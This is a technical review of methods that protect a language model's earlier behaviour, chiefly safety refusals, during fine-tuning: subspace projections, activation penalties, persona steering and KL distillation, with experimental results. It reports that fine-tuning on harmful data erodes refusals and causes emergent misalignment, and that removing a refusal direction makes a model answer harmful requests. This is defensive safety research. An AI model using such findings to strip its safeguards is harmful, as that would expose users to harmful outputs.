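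$$(1-\beta)\,C_{new} - \beta\,C_{old}.$$

These are directions in which the new task varies a lot and the old behavior varies little. Suppose one direction has a variance of 10 on the new task and 2 on the old behavior, and another has 3 and 0.1. The first scores higher at $\beta = 0.5$ (4 against 1.45), but the second scores higher at $\beta = 0.9$ (0.21 against −0.8). SC-LoRA uses the chosen directions as the starting columns of $B$, sets $A = B^\top W_0$, and subtracts the starting value of $BA$ from the frozen weights so that the model begins unchanged.

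Luo and colleagues trained Llama-2-7B-Chat on math problems with 1% harmful examples mixed in. Before training, 1.2% of its answers to malicious questions received the worst harmfulness score. At a low learning rate, plain LoRA kept that figure at 1.2% but reached only 31.7% on GSM8K. At a learning rate five times higher, it reached 41.9% on GSM8K, but 41.5% of its answers to malicious questions received the worst score. SC-LoRA with $\beta = 0.9$ scored 45.3% on GSM8K and kept the worst-rated share at 1.2%. World knowledge was harder to preserve. After math training with $\beta = 0.8$, accuracy on the question set NQ-open fell from 18.9% to 10.6%, even though the protected examples came from the same set. All these results come from a single seed. Luo and colleagues point out that SC-LoRA is only an initialization, so protection can weaken in longer or harder training.

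*Fora* (Zhou and Xie, 2026) enforces the constraint throughout training. It runs 500–1,000 unlabeled inputs for the old skill through the model. At each layer, it computes the covariance of the input vectors, puts the top 16 eigenvectors in $Q$, and multiplies the update by $I - QQ^\top$ on the input side. An output-side projector also blocks changes along the 100 strongest output directions of $W_0$. The full method adds a narrow channel that rescales the weaker singular values of $W_0$. This channel can respond to protected inputs, so full Fora doesn't strictly satisfy $\Delta W x = 0$, but its results were almost the same as the projector-only version's.

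The main experiment tests whether the source of the directions matters. Zhou and Xie first trained Qwen3-1.7B to translate between English and Chinese, then on COGS, a task of converting sentences into logical formulas. They compared activation-derived input directions with the 100 strongest input directions of $W_0$ and kept everything else in the full-rank update the same. The table gives averages over five seeds for the versions with projectors only.

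| Training | Translation perplexity | COGS accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Before COGS | 4.35 | – |
| Full-rank, no protection | 4.74 | 99.0 |
| Full-rank, weight-derived directions | 4.86 | 98.9 |
| Full-rank, activation-derived directions | 4.39 | 98.6 |
| LoRA, no protection | 4.54 | 95.4 |
| LoRA, weight-derived directions (OPLoRA) | 4.54 | 94.4 |
| LoRA, activation-derived directions | 4.38 | 94.6 |
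| LoRA, activation-derived starting point (CorDA) | 4.38 | 94.2 |

Keeping updates out of directions derived from the weights gave no protection in either setting, while keeping them out of 16 directions derived from activations prevented nearly all of the rise in perplexity. A weight matrix has strong directions for everything the model does, and those need not be the ones that matter for translation. The LoRA methods' COGS accuracies differ by no more than the variation between seeds.

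For adapters, though, the projector helped little. The chrF score, a standard measure of translation quality, was 0.414 after plain LoRA and 0.413 with the projector, so plain LoRA had barely damaged the translations. CorDA, which uses activations only to choose the adapter's starting point, did as well as a projector that acts at every step. A task that causes severe forgetting would better test whether strict enforcement is worthwhile.

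### Projections meant for safety

Refusals are an obvious behavior to protect, and harmful prompts for finding the directions are easy to obtain. SafeLoRA is the earliest of the three methods here. *SaLoRA* (Li, Si and colleagues, 2025) describes how SafeLoRA gets its projection directions from the difference between the weights of a chat model and those of its base version, so it cannot be used when the base model is unavailable. SafeLoRA keeps the part of the finished update that lies along these directions and discards the rest, while the other methods do the reverse.

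SaLoRA keeps updates away from safety features. Li and colleagues trained simple classifiers on the internal features of Llama-2-7B-Chat to tell harmful prompts with safe responses from harmless ones. After LoRA fine-tuning, the accuracy of these classifiers dropped by more than 10% at each layer, so the features had shifted. To prevent this, SaLoRA runs about 300 harmful prompts and their safe responses through the original model, takes the top singular vectors $U$ of each layer's outputs, and adds a fixed module $I - UU^\top$ after the adapter. Because this module makes training harder, SaLoRA also initializes $A$ and $B$ with directions useful for the new task. Li and colleagues report that SaLoRA preserved safety better than other adapter methods, with comparable or better results on the new tasks.

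Taking directions from the responses as well as the prompts is sensible, because a model writing a refusal also processes its own words, and directions taken from the prompts alone may not cover them.

GuardSpace, introduced in *A Guardrail for Safety Preservation* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2025), applies a stricter constraint based on each layer's inputs. It computes the covariance of those inputs on 520 harmful prompts and allows updates only in its null space, the directions in which the inputs have no component. It also starts the adapter from the parts of $W_0$ that contribute least to the layer's outputs on harmful prompts. The table shows results on GSM8K, listing the percentage of harmful answers to malicious prompts and then accuracy on the math problems. In the last two columns, a tenth of the training data was harmful.

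| Method | Llama-2-7B-Chat, clean data | Llama-2-7B-Chat, 10% harmful | Qwen-2-7B-Instruct, 10% harmful |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 2.4 / 13.8 | 2.4 / 13.8 | 4.8 / 49.0 |
| LoRA | 8.8 / 24.6 | 56.0 / 23.8 | 30.0 / 66.4 |
| SafeLoRA | 8.8 / 24.6 | 36.0 / 23.6 | 10.4 / 50.4 |
| GuardSpace | 2.8 / 26.0 | 3.6 / 28.0 | 3.2 / 65.4 |

GuardSpace kept the rate of harmful answers close to its original level without a clear loss of learning. Nearly all of the protection came from the projector. Without it, 52.0% of the Llama model's answers were harmful, compared with 5.2% when the projector was combined with ordinary LoRA initialization. SafeLoRA had no effect on harmfulness or accuracy with clean data. On Qwen, SafeLoRA made the model much safer than plain LoRA did, but it removed most of what the model had learned, leaving accuracy only 1.4 points higher than before fine-tuning.

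The differences are largest when the training data contains harmful examples. With clean data, plain LoRA raised the rate of harmful answers by 6.4 points, which is the relevant figure for anyone who trusts their dataset. The comparisons also did not test whether the models refuse harmless requests.

### Are safety directions separate?

These methods would work best if safety had its own directions, which an update could avoid without losing anything useful. Ponkshe, Shah and colleagues looked for such directions in five Llama and Qwen models and found none (*Safety Subspaces are Not Linearly Distinct*, 2025).

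Researchers took the strongest directions of the weight change that turns a base model into an aligned one. They fine-tuned on math problems or on harmful answers and kept only the part of each update along those directions. They repeated the analysis with models they had trained only for safety. Keeping these directions made the math update more useful and the harmful update more harmful than keeping random ones did. Any change along these directions seems to have a large effect on the model.

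Filtering a mixed update gave a similar result. Before training, Qwen-2.5-3B solved 61% of GSM8K problems and had a harmfulness score of 1.47 on a scale from 1 to 5. Training on 80% math and 20% harmful data raised these to 73% and 1.99. A projection using half of the alignment directions lowered them to 65% and 1.69, and a projection using random directions lowered them to 64% and 1.57. Both projections undid much of the gain in math accuracy along with the increase in harmfulness.

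Ponkshe and colleagues also measured how much the dominant directions of different updates overlap. The greatest overlap was between harmful and useful updates. If safety had its own subspace, alignment and harmful updates should have overlapped most, because both would act there, in opposite ways. Activations showed no clear separation either. Harmful prompts sometimes overlapped more with math problems than with a second set of harmful prompts.

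This evidence is strongest against SafeLoRA, which relies on the same difference between aligned and base weights. It is weaker against SaLoRA and GuardSpace, because Ponkshe and colleagues did not train a model with a projector built from activations. Their overlap measure also concentrates on the directions with the most energy, but a behavior can depend on a low-energy direction. Zhou and Xie cite earlier evidence that a few activation directions can control refusal.

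GuardSpace can also work without a separate safety subspace. If its adapter cannot respond to harmful prompts, it cannot learn from the harmful examples in the training data, even if the protected directions also serve other purposes. The adapter can still learn math as long as math problems have some component outside the protected space. The overlap that Ponkshe and colleagues found would then make learning harder, but not protection impossible.

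The protected directions in GuardSpace may be quite general. Zhang and colleagues tried three sources of prompts for the projector, and all of them worked. The lowest harmfulness came from RealToxicityPrompts, which consists of sentence openings from web text rather than requests for help with a crime. A projector built from the same number of ordinary prompts would be a useful control. If that projector protected refusals equally well, there would be little reason to think the method had found directions specific to safety.

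### When too little room is left to learn

The number of protected directions is a poor measure of how much room remains for learning, because even a few can matter if the new task depends on them. Fora's 16 directions are under 1% of the 2,048 dimensions in Qwen3-1.7B's main internal vectors, and changing the number from 4 to 64 made little difference. But when Zhou and Xie protected math and trained on translation, the projector lowered the translation score (chrF) from 0.396 to 0.390, while reducing the drop on GSM8K from 2.3 points to 0.9. Protecting several skills means combining their directions, which leaves less room for learning.

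In Lu and colleagues' tests of CLoRA, the number of directions that could be protected before accuracy fell depended on the task. Common-sense accuracy was highest with 2,048 directions, the most they tried. GSM8K accuracy peaked at 64.6% with 128 directions and fell to 63.5% with 256, still above plain LoRA's 60.6%. The drop is small, but it supports their advice to protect fewer directions when the new task is hard.

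A strict null space can disappear when there are many prompts. For example, 520 prompts of 20 tokens each supply 10,400 input vectors, which is generally enough to span all 4,096 dimensions of a layer. No direction then has an eigenvalue of exactly zero, so every update is forbidden. An implementation therefore needs a cutoff below which an eigenvalue counts as zero. A higher cutoff leaves more room for learning but protects less. Using too few prompts also gives too little protection. With 120 prompts, 24.8% of GuardSpace's answers were harmful, compared with 4–6% with more than 220.

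It is possible to estimate the cost before training. Collect a layer's input vectors as the columns of a matrix $X$ and compute the share of their squared length that lies in the protected space:

$$\rho = \frac{\|Q^\top X\|_F^2}{\|X\|_F^2}.$$

This share should be high for old examples that were not used to choose $Q$, and low for the new task. If $\rho$ is 0.9 for a new input, a rank-1 update aimed at that input keeps only a tenth of its effect after projection, so it must be ten times stronger to have the same effect. Xie and Alanwar's results on intruder dimensions suggest that such a strong update can damage behavior outside the protected space. Subtracting the average activation first makes the estimate more informative, because activations for all text share a large component that may have little to do with either task.

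A sensible approach is to start with a small $k$ and raise it until old behavior stops improving or the new task begins to suffer. If the new task suffers first, it and the old behavior depend on the same directions, and a penalty that allows small changes in those directions is a better choice than blocking all changes.

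## Penalizing or steering activations

Such a penalty can act directly on the activations. The weights can then change in any way that keeps the activations close to the reference model's on a chosen set of inputs.

### The feature-distance penalty

Mukhoti, Gal and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-tuning can cripple your foundation model; preserving features may be the solution*, introduced the simplest version, LDIFS (ℓ2 distance in feature space). In a transformer, it usually applies to the residual stream, the vector that each token carries from layer to layer and to which every layer adds. If $h_\ell(x)$ is that vector after layer $\ell$ and $S$ is a set of chosen layers, the loss is

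$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{new} + \lambda \sum_{\ell \in S} \|h_\ell^{tuned}(x) - h_\ell^{ref}(x)\|^2.$$

The original experiments used image models and trained all their weights. Mukhoti and colleagues compared features at five points spread through the network. They scaled the features from each point to length 1 so that layers with large activations would not dominate the comparison. The inputs $x$ were the new task's training images, so the method needed no old data.

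Most of the tests used CLIP, a model that matches images with captions. The researchers fine-tuned it on one of ten image-classification tasks, froze it, and trained a new linear classifier on its features for each of several other tasks. They then compared the accuracy with the original model's. The table gives averages over the ten fine-tunes and the results for fine-tuning on SVHN, a set of photographed house numbers, which caused the most forgetting. All three methods started from a classifier layer trained on frozen features.

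| Method | New task, average | Change on other tasks, average | New task, SVHN | Change on other tasks after SVHN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain fine-tuning | 91.6 | −2.6 | 97.5 | −8.7 |
| L2 penalty on weight changes | 90.7 | +0.3 | 96.5 | −2.1 |
| LDIFS | 91.7 | +0.9 | 97.0 | −0.3 |

LDIFS prevented more forgetting than the weight penalty and learned the new tasks as well as plain fine-tuning. Its models moved further from the original weights than those trained with the weight penalty, but their features stayed closer to the original ones, even on image datasets not used in training. Matching only the last layer's features worked less well.

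This measure can understate forgetting, because a new linear classifier can recover information that the model itself no longer uses. However, LDIFS also did well with CLIP's original caption-based classifier. When someone fine-tunes a language model, nobody retrains the layers that read the features, so the model can stop refusing a request even though its features still contain the information behind the refusal.

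Kaczér, Jørgenvåg and colleagues (2026), in *In-Training Defenses Against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models*, applied LDIFS to LoRA. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on subtly harmful advice, which can cause emergent misalignment, meaning harmful behavior across subjects far from the training data. They applied the penalty at every fifth layer and every token position. After training on bad medical advice, 19.8% of the model's answers to unrelated questions were misaligned without the penalty and 20.2% with it.

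The feature-distance penalty may have been too weak, since strengths from 0.01 to 1 all gave similar results and the model learned the harmful advice as readily as without the penalty. The result does not rule out feature-distance penalties for language models. In the GeRe experiments, matching features on general text reduced forgetting in a fully fine-tuned language model.

### Why a plain distance can miss what matters

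A stronger penalty would still have the weakness that squared distance weights every direction equally. Suppose a layer has two orthogonal unit directions, $r$ and $t$. Moving by 1 along $r$ changes the log-odds of a refusal by 4, while moving by 1 along $t$, which mostly affects word choice, changes them by only 0.1. On a harmful prompt, the reference model has log-odds of 3, a 95% chance of refusing.

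| Change to the activation | Squared distance | New log-odds of refusal | Chance of refusal |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 along $r$ | 1 | −1.0 | 27% |
| −3 along $t$ | 9 | 2.7 | 94% |

The penalty on the harmless change is nine times the penalty on the change that destroys the refusal. Raising $\lambda$ multiplies both penalties by the same factor, so it cannot correct the ratio. Scaling each layer to length 1 does not correct it either, because that balances the layers but not the directions within each layer.

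A more general penalty on a change $\delta$ is $\delta^\top M\delta$, where the matrix $M$ determines how heavily each direction is penalized. LDIFS corresponds to $M = I$. Choosing $M = rr^\top$ gives $(r^\top\delta)^2$, which is 1 for the first change in the table and 0 for the second. This penalty requires finding $r$ first, and it protects only against changes along $r$. A plain distance is therefore better for preserving many skills that nobody has listed, and a targeted penalty is better for preserving a known behavior such as refusal.

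### Penalizing movement along the refusal direction

Du, Fan and colleagues (2025), in *Anchoring Refusal Direction*, built a targeted penalty for LoRA called ProCon. At each layer, they average the activations at the last token of harmful instructions, subtract the average for harmless ones, and scale the difference to length 1. The result is the refusal direction $r_\ell$. Before training, they record the component of every response token's activation along $r_\ell$. During training, they add

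$$\alpha\sum_\ell\sum_j \left|\,r_\ell^\top h_{\ell,j}^{tuned} - r_\ell^\top h_{\ell,j}^{ref}\,\right|$$

to the loss, where $j$ runs over the response tokens and $\alpha$ is the strength of the penalty, not LoRA's scale.

They trained three chat models with rank-8 adapters on reasoning problems and ordinary dialogue. When they recomputed the refusal direction during plain LoRA training, it had turned away from its original position, most sharply in the first epoch, so they also tried a strong penalty for the first few epochs followed by ordinary training. The table gives the percentage of attack prompts that did not produce a recognizable refusal, followed by accuracy on the reasoning task.

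| Training | Llama-2-7B | Llama-3-8B | Qwen2-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 6.1 / 41.6 | 5.7 / 73.6 | 18.9 / 63.4 |
| Plain LoRA | 61.2 / 66.0 | 71.3 / 76.6 | 69.1 / 75.0 |
| Mild penalty throughout | 28.8 / 66.2 | 62.7 / 76.4 | 36.3 / 74.8 |
| Strong penalty early | 20.5 / 66.4 | 37.9 / 77.0 | 33.5 / 75.6 |
| Strong penalty early, 1,000 safety examples | 12.9 / 67.0 | 9.2 / 76.2 | 17.6 / 76.0 |

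The penalty preserved much of the refusal behavior and barely reduced performance on the new task, but it was not enough when used with harmless data alone. A penalty measured only on math and dialogue does not prevent the adapter from changing the refusal component on harmful requests. Adding safety examples fixes this problem, and they also help without the penalty. On Llama-2, 1,000 safety examples alone reduced the attack success rate to 35.3%, and combining them with the penalty reduced it to 12.9%.

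Refusal may involve several directions. *RefusalGuard* (Asif and Amiri, 2026) extracts a small set of them, $B_{ref}$, and penalizes $\|B_{ref}B_{ref}^\top\delta\|^2$. It trains small edits to the activations (an adapter type called ReFT) instead of a LoRA update, but the same penalty could be used with LoRA by setting $\delta$ to the difference between activations with the adapter on and off.

Asif and Amiri trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on ten harmful examples, once with LoRA and once with RefusalGuard. AdvBench attacks then succeeded 70.5% of the time against the LoRA model and 0.9% against the RefusalGuard model. On a separate harmfulness rating, 67% of the LoRA model's answers and 21% of the RefusalGuard model's got the worst score, so the 0.9% probably overstates the protection. The RefusalGuard model scored lower on the GSM8K math test, with 67.0% against 76.0% for LoRA. The two methods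 use different adapters, so the penalty may not explain all of the difference in safety or math.

### Persona vectors and preventive steering

Sometimes the aim is to stop a model from picking up an unwanted trait, such as flattery or malice, that would displace its earlier behavior. Kaczér and colleagues credit Chen and colleagues (2025) with a method that needs no penalty. It starts from a persona vector, a direction in the activations that corresponds to the trait. For "evil", the steps are:

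1. Ask the model a set of questions under two system prompts, one telling it to be evil and one telling it to be helpful.
2. Use another model as a judge, and keep only the questions where both prompts had the intended effect.
3. Average the activations at layer $\ell$ over the tokens of each response, giving $h_+^\ell(q_i)$ for the evil answer and $h_-^\ell(q_i)$ for the helpful one.
4. Subtract one average from the other:

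$$e^\ell = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^N h_+^\ell(q_i) - \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^N h_-^\ell(q_i).$$

According to *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), the usual choice is the layer where adding the vector changes behavior most. Preventive steering then adds $\alpha e^\ell$ to $h^\ell$ throughout fine-tuning and removes the vector afterwards.

Steering a model toward a bad trait during training can keep it from learning that trait, as a small example shows. Suppose that fitting the new data requires a component of 5 along the trait's direction, and the reference model produces 1. Ordinary training changes the weights until the model produces the other 4 itself. If the steering vector supplies 4 during training, the weights no longer need to change in that direction, and the component is still 1 once the vector is removed. If the vector supplies 6, training pushes the model's own component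 down to −1. Steering also affects training on harmless data. If fitting that data requires a component of only 1, training with the vector still pushes the model's own component below 1.

In Kaczér and colleagues' medical experiment, steering with an evil vector reduced misaligned answers to unrelated questions from 19.8% to 0.2%. It also reduced harmful answers to medical questions from 51.7% to 29.7%, so it blocked some of what the data directly taught. Blocking harmful advice is welcome, but the same effect would be a problem if the new task legitimately needed the blocked trait. Steering did not impair learning on two harmless supervised tasks, which agrees with Chen and colleagues' earlier findings.

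Steering during reinforcement learning greatly reduced accuracy. Ordinary training on math problems raised Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct's accuracy from 66.3% to 90.7%, but training with the evil vector at $\alpha = 5$ lowered it to 38.3%. A likely reason is that the model writes its own training answers in reinforcement learning, so steering distorts them, whereas the correct text is fixed in supervised training.

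The vector can also affect behavior other than the trait. In *Safety Side Effects of Preventative Persona Steering*, Tang, Murillo and colleagues (2026) trained three models on examples of flattery or made-up facts, with steering strengths from 0 to 3. Steering barely changed general knowledge scores, which is why earlier work had recommended the method, but it did change refusals. On Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the strongest steering against made-up facts cut the success rate of harmful requests in HarmBench from 72.3% to 4.4%, although the model still showed the trait at a level of 77%.

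That side effect improved safety, partly because training on made-up facts had weakened refusals. With the flattery vector, the direction of the change depended on the model and the test. For Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the success rate of HarmBench attacks rose from 8.2% to 11.9%, while compliance with unsafe XSTest prompts fell from 8.5% to about 6.5%. Each figure comes from a single run, so the small changes are uncertain, but the large ones show that a persona vector can be entangled with refusal, much as Ponkshe and colleagues found for safety directions in general.

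### Removing a concept during training

Concept ablation fine-tuning takes the opposite approach. Instead of adding an unwanted direction, it removes it. If the columns of $U$ are orthogonal unit vectors for the unwanted concepts, each training step replaces the activation $h$ with

$$h' = (I - UU^\top)h.$$

Later layers cannot use the removed concept to lower the loss, and no gradient passes back through it to earlier layers. After training, the removal stops and the model runs normally. Unlike the projections in the previous section, which permanently restrict the weight update, this method restricts what the model can use only during training.

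The directions often come from a sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites each activation as a sum of a few directions from a large collection. A person or another model then reads the texts that activate each direction and decides whether that direction represents an unwanted concept.

The results depend on which concepts are chosen. *Making Clinical Language Models Auditable* (2026) tests a related method on ClinicalBERT, a small model trained on medical notes. Blocking directions related to artifacts in the data improved the model's predictions, while blocking the same number of directions related to mortality made them worse. The experiment measured prediction, so it is only indirect evidence about preserving old behavior.

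Ablation can fail if the model also represents the concept in other directions, because training can then use those directions. The concept returns when ablation stops, so later layers receive activations unlike those they received in training. All tests of old behavior should run with ablation switched off.

### Layers, token positions and anchor inputs

When penalizing a plain distance between activations, several layers spread through the model are a better starting point than the last layer alone. ProCon penalizes every layer, which adds little overhead because it compares one number per token instead of a whole vector. Steering usually acts on a single layer. Retrieval models are a special case because their output is a vector. *When Synthetic Data Hurts* (2026) penalizes the squared distance between the final embeddings of a LoRA-tuned retriever and those of the frozen original.

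The constrained token positions should match the behavior. A persona vector is an average of activations over the response, so it makes sense to constrain response tokens. For refusals, the last prompt token and the first few response tokens are especially important, because the model begins to refuse or comply there.

The choice of anchor inputs matters at least as much. Old prompts with the reference model's own answers are a better choice than the new training data, because penalizing activation changes on the new data would work against learning it.

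Comparing activations requires a reference pass, which runs the same input with the adapter off and without storing gradients. Kaczér and colleagues call the extra training overhead negligible, but by a rough count it could be larger. The forward and backward passes of a LoRA step together take about as much computation as two forward passes, so a reference pass on every batch could add up to half as much again. Applying the penalty on every fourth step would reduce that to about an eighth.

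If the anchor set is fixed, the reference values can be computed in a single pass before training. For 10 million tokens, 32 layers and 16-bit numbers, storing one component per token and layer takes 640 megabytes. Storing full vectors of 4,096 dimensions would take about 2.6 terabytes, so penalizing the plain distance between vectors generally means repeating the reference pass during training.

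### Checking that a direction controls the behavior

Subtracting one average activation from another always gives a direction, but that direction may reflect the topic or length of the prompts rather than the behavior. *Beyond Surface Alignment* (2025) says that adding a refusal direction should make the model refuse harmless requests, and removing it should make the model answer harmful ones. Both tests need prompts that were not used to compute the direction. Repeating the tests with a random direction of the same length shows whether any change of that size would have the same effect, and reading the answers shows whether the model still writes coherently.

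The first step fails for some traits because the model will not express them even when instructed to. *What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist* (2026) finds that a vector from a related fine-tuned model can sometimes be used instead. Vectors can also work across versions of a model. In *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026), vectors from very early in the pretraining of Apertus-8B could still steer the finished chat model.

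That makes it reasonable to keep a direction fixed during a short fine-tune. *Beyond Surface Alignment* also tried recomputing the refusal direction during training, but the result was unstable and often failed the two conditions. Du and colleagues found that the direction can still drift, so both tests are worth repeating on the finished model. If the old direction no longer controls refusals, a low penalty is weak evidence that the refusals survived.

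## Holding the outputs to the original model

Comparing the output probabilities of the two models avoids the need to find the right direction. If the tuned model gives the same probabilities as the reference model on a harmful prompt, it refuses just as often, whatever has changed inside it. Training the tuned model to match these probabilities is distillation, with the reference model as the teacher. This method needs no importance estimate or choice of layers, but it needs anchor inputs on which to compare the models, and choosing them poorly can leave old behavior unprotected.

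### The adapter-off teacher

With an unmerged LoRA adapter, the same network can be both teacher and student, since switching the adapter off restores the reference model. For an anchor text $x$ of $T$ tokens, the loss is

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{new} + \frac{\beta}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\mathrm{KL}\big(p_{ref}(\cdot|x_{<t})\,\|\,p_{tuned}(\cdot|x_{<t})\big),$$

where $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty. One training step goes as follows:

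1. Switch the adapter off, run the anchor text without storing gradients, and keep the probabilities at every position.
2. Switch the adapter on, run the anchor text again, and compute the KL divergence at every position.
3. Run a batch of new-task examples, add the two losses, and update $A$ and $B$.

The penalty and its gradient are both zero at the first step, so the penalty affects training only after the model has changed. As with a penalty on $BA$, changing the factors without changing the model leaves the penalty the same.

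*DualOPSD* (2026) takes this sharing further, with three models using a single copy of the large weights. It trains a student adapter and a teacher adapter on one frozen model, with separate optimizers, and also scores the frozen model without either adapter.

The probabilities take up a lot of space. With a vocabulary of 152,000 tokens, a single text of 2,048 tokens has 311 million of them, or about 0.6 gigabytes in 16-bit numbers. Saving them in advance for 10 million anchor tokens would take 3 terabytes. *Rethinking RL for LLM Reasoning* (2026) trained LoRA students on stored values for only the teacher's 64 most likely tokens at each position. Its teacher was a separately trained model, but the same shortcut works for a reference model. At six bytes per entry, 10 million tokens then need about 4 gigabytes. Storing one more entry for the total probability of all other tokens is worthwhile,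 because if the software instead rescales the 64 probabilities to sum to 1, the tuned model can move probability to an unlisted token without penalty.

### What each direction of KL punishes

Forward KL, written KL(reference ‖ tuned), averages over the reference model's next-token distribution, so it grows when the tuned model gives low probability to tokens the reference model often produces. Reverse KL averages over the tuned model's distribution instead, and grows when the tuned model produces tokens the reference model almost never does.

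Suppose the reference model gives three possible answers probabilities of 50%, 49% and 1%.

| Tuned model's probabilities | Forward KL | Reverse KL |
|---|---|---|
| 98%, 1%, 1% (drops the second answer) | 1.57 | 0.62 |
| 30%, 30%, 40% (starts giving the third) | 0.46 | 1.18 |

Forward KL gives the larger penalty when the fine-tuned model stops producing the second answer, which could be an honest "I don't know", while reverse KL does so when the model starts producing the third, which could be harmful.

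Reverse KL loses its grip once a behavior has gone, however. For a choice between refusing and complying, let $p$ and $q$ be the reference and tuned models' probabilities of refusing, and let $z_{ref}$ and $z_{tuned}$ be the corresponding log-odds. The gradients with respect to $z_{tuned}$ are

$$\text{forward: } q - p, \qquad \text{reverse: } q(1-q)(z_{tuned} - z_{ref}).$$

If fine-tuning has cut the chance of refusal from 99% to 0.06%, the forward KL gradient has a size of 0.99, but the reverse KL gradient is only 0.007 because $q$, the fine-tuned model's probability of refusing, is almost zero. Forward KL is therefore a safer default for refusals.

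Forward and reverse KL also need different anchor text. The KL divergence between whole answers is the sum of the divergences at each token, averaged over text sampled from the model that comes first in the formula. For forward KL, that is the reference model, which can write its answers once, before training. Reverse KL needs fresh answers from the tuned model throughout training. Reinforcement learning already produces these, so reverse KL is convenient there. Either direction can be computed at each token of a fixed text, but unless the text was sampled from the first model, the total doesn't measure the divergence between whole answers.

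### Why EWC neglects confident behavior

Close to the reference model, a KL penalty and EWC are nearly the same thing. Let $\delta$ be the change in the weights, and let $g_y$ and $H_y$ be the first and second derivatives of $\log p(y)$ at the reference weights. Then

$$\log p_{\theta^*+\delta}(y) \approx \log p_{\theta^*}(y) + \delta^\top g_y + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\delta^\top H_y\,\delta.$$

The forward KL is the average of $\log p_{\theta^*}(y) - \log p_{\theta^*+\delta}(y)$ over outputs $y$ from the reference model. Probabilities always sum to 1, which forces the average of $g_y$ to be zero and the average of $H_y$ to be $-\mathbb{E}[g_y g_y^\top] = -F$, where $F$ is the full Fisher matrix. What remains is

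$$\mathrm{KL}(p_{\theta^*}\,\|\,p_{\theta^*+\delta}) \approx \tfrac{1}{2}\,\delta^\top F\,\delta.$$

For small weight changes, forward and reverse KL between the original and fine-tuned models' outputs have the same quadratic approximation, given by the Fisher information matrix $F$. The choice of direction therefore matters only after the fine-tuned model has moved some distance from the original. Elastic weight consolidation (EWC) uses the same approximation but keeps only the diagonal of $F$.

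The approximation is poor for behavior to which the model assigns a probability near 1. For a two-way choice in which one option has probability $p$, the Fisher information of the log-odds is $p(1-p)$, so the quadratic estimate for a log-odds shift of $s$ is $\frac{1}{2}p(1-p)s^2$. The table applies this to a model that originally refuses with probability 0.99.

| Shift in log-odds | New chance of refusal | True forward KL | Quadratic estimate |
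|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 97% | 0.007 | 0.005 |
| −3 | 83% | 0.14 | 0.04 |
| −6 | 20% | 1.55 | 0.18 |

When the chance of refusal has dropped to 20%, the quadratic estimate is about a ninth of the true divergence, and its pull back toward refusal is 13 times weaker than the true divergence's (0.06 against 0.79). This error comes from the shape of the output probabilities alone, so it would remain even if the log-odds were a linear function of the weights and EWC had the complete Fisher matrix.

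Raising $\lambda$ doesn't solve the problem, because it also strengthens the penalty on uncertain choices. A 50–50 choice has a Fisher information of 0.25, 25 times the refusal's. For the same shift of −6, its true KL is 2.3 and its quadratic estimate is 4.5. EWC therefore protects uncertain choices too much and nearly certain ones too little. A true KL penalty also only weakly resists the first small shift in a confident refusal, but it resists more strongly as the refusal starts to fail.

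### Anchoring on the new task's inputs

The new training data is the most convenient source of anchors, since it is already loaded and needs no collecting. But a KL penalty on those inputs competes directly with learning. Suppose both parts of the loss apply at the same position, and the training data gives $y$ as the correct next token. If the model can fit that position freely, the loss is lowest at

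$$p_{tuned}(y) = \frac{1+\beta\,p_{ref}(y)}{1+\beta}.$$

If the reference model gave a token a probability of 1%, the new probability stops at about 50% with $\beta = 1$ and at 91% with $\beta = 0.1$. On separate anchor text, only the KL term applies, so no other loss term at that position pulls the model away from the reference.

The more serious problem is that the two models can agree on new inputs and still differ on old ones. Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *RL Forgets! Towards Continual Policy Optimization*, prove a bound that shows which inputs matter. Let $R_{ref}$ and $R_{tuned}$ be the average rewards on an old task before and after the new training, $\Delta R_{max}$ the range between the highest and lowest possible reward, and $H$ the maximum answer length in tokens. Let $\bar D$ be the average forward KL per token, measured on old prompts and along answers written by the old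 model. Then

$$|R_{ref} - R_{tuned}| \le \Delta R_{max}\sqrt{\frac{H\bar D}{2}}.$$

The proof has three steps. First, the average reward can change by at most $\Delta R_{max}$ times the total variation distance, which is the largest difference between the probabilities the two models give to any set of answers. Second, Pinsker's inequality limits that distance to $\sqrt{\mathrm{KL}/2}$, where the KL is between whole answers. Third, this KL is the sum of the token-level divergences, which equals $H\bar D$.

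If answers are 100 tokens long, a $\bar D$ of 0.0002 guarantees that accuracy falls by at most 10 points. For answers of 2,048 tokens, the same guarantee requires a $\bar D$ below 0.00001, so the bound is too loose to predict forgetting in a model that reasons at length. The bound is still useful because it shows that KL should be measured on old prompts. A small KL on new prompts gives no such guarantee unless they are similar to the old ones.

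Luo and colleagues tested this by training Qwen3-VL models with reinforcement learning on five visual tasks in sequence: medical questions, navigation, mathematics, puzzles and financial charts. They updated all the weights. The basic algorithm was GRPO, which samples several answers to each prompt and reinforces the better ones. One version added a reverse KL penalty on the current task's prompts, with a strength of 0.04. The table gives average accuracy over the five tasks, with each task measured right after training on it and again at the end of the sequence.

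| Model and training | Right after each task | End of sequence |
|---|---|---|
| 2B, no KL penalty | 55.9 | 44.3 |
| 2B, KL on current prompts | 48.8 | 42.3 |
| 4B, no KL penalty | 59.3 | 48.5 |
| 4B, KL on current prompts | 58.7 | 52.2 |

Luo and colleagues conclude that the penalty fails to prevent forgetting and hinders learning. This fits the 2B result, where the model learned much less and ended with a lower score. On the 4B model, though, the penalty reduced learning by less than one point and raised final accuracy by almost four points. In both cases, it reduced the gap between the two columns from about 11 points to 6.5. A penalty on new prompts can preserve some earlier performance, but not reliably, and results from a single penalty strength are weak evidence about the best available trade-off. Even with the penalty, the 4B model's navigation accuracy fell from 53.9% to 32.7% over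 the three later tasks.

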